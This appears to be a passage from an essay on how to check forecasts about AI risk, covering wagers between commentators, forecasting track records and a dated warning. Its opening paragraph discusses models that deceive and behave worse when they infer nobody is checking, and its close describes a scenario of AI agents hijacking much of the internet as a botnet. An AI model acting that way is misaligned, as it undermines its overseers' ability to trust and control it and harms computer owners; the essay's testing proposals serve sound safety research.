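Researchers can test a forecast's stated mechanism without waiting for the disaster. Physicists did this before the first nuclear test, when they calculated whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. AI researchers have no equations as good as those. But if training rewards systems for seeming honest, and so produces systems that deceive, models should behave worse when their inputs suggest that nobody is checking. Laboratories can test for this now and measure whether it gets worse as models improve.

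Bets make people define what they mean. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, the economist Bryan Caplan agrees to pay Karnofsky $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times, or at most half, what it was in 2024. Otherwise Karnofsky will pay him $1,000. At those odds, Karnofsky's side is worth taking for anyone who puts the chance of either outcome above about 17 per cent. Output would have to grow by about 7 per cent a year for twenty years to quadruple. Karnofsky took the bet even though he believes his side would have lost in every earlier twenty-year period in history.

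DeBoer has offered Alexander a bet of his own, quoted in the economist Arnold Kling's *AI and the Economy*. DeBoer wins if the American economy stays "normal" until February 2029. The conditions, listed in *zeshen's shortform*, include unemployment of no more than 18 per cent and output between 30 per cent below and 35 per cent above its level in February 2026. These limits are very generous to deBoer, since output could grow by 10 per cent a year, several times its usual rate, and stay within them. But he loses if any one official category of jobs shrinks by half. The forum user zeshen, who otherwise sided with him, thought this could easily happen in a small category for ordinary reasons.

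Bets on extinction itself are less informative, because someone who bet on it and won couldn't collect. Caplan avoided this problem in 2017 by paying Yudkowsky $100 upfront. Yudkowsky has to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030. But someone who didn't believe in the danger at all might accept the same terms as a loan at about 5.5 per cent a year above inflation.

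Track records help on the questions they cover. *AI 2027*'s forecasts have run somewhat ahead of events, and Pinker's doubts about language models have mostly turned out wrong. Each new model will also test the claim in Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that AI will keep improving until it surpasses people. But this evidence all concerns what AI can do, and nobody has much of a record yet on whether people will keep control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that skill at one kind of forecast may not carry over to another.

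Dario Amodei has come close to making a forecast that would start such a record. In his essay of 12 September 2026, he raised the possibility that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could turn much of the internet into a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. The warning has a date and a mechanism, and security companies would notice smaller versions of such a takeover. But he gave no probability, so he could claim to have been right whatever happens by September 2027.
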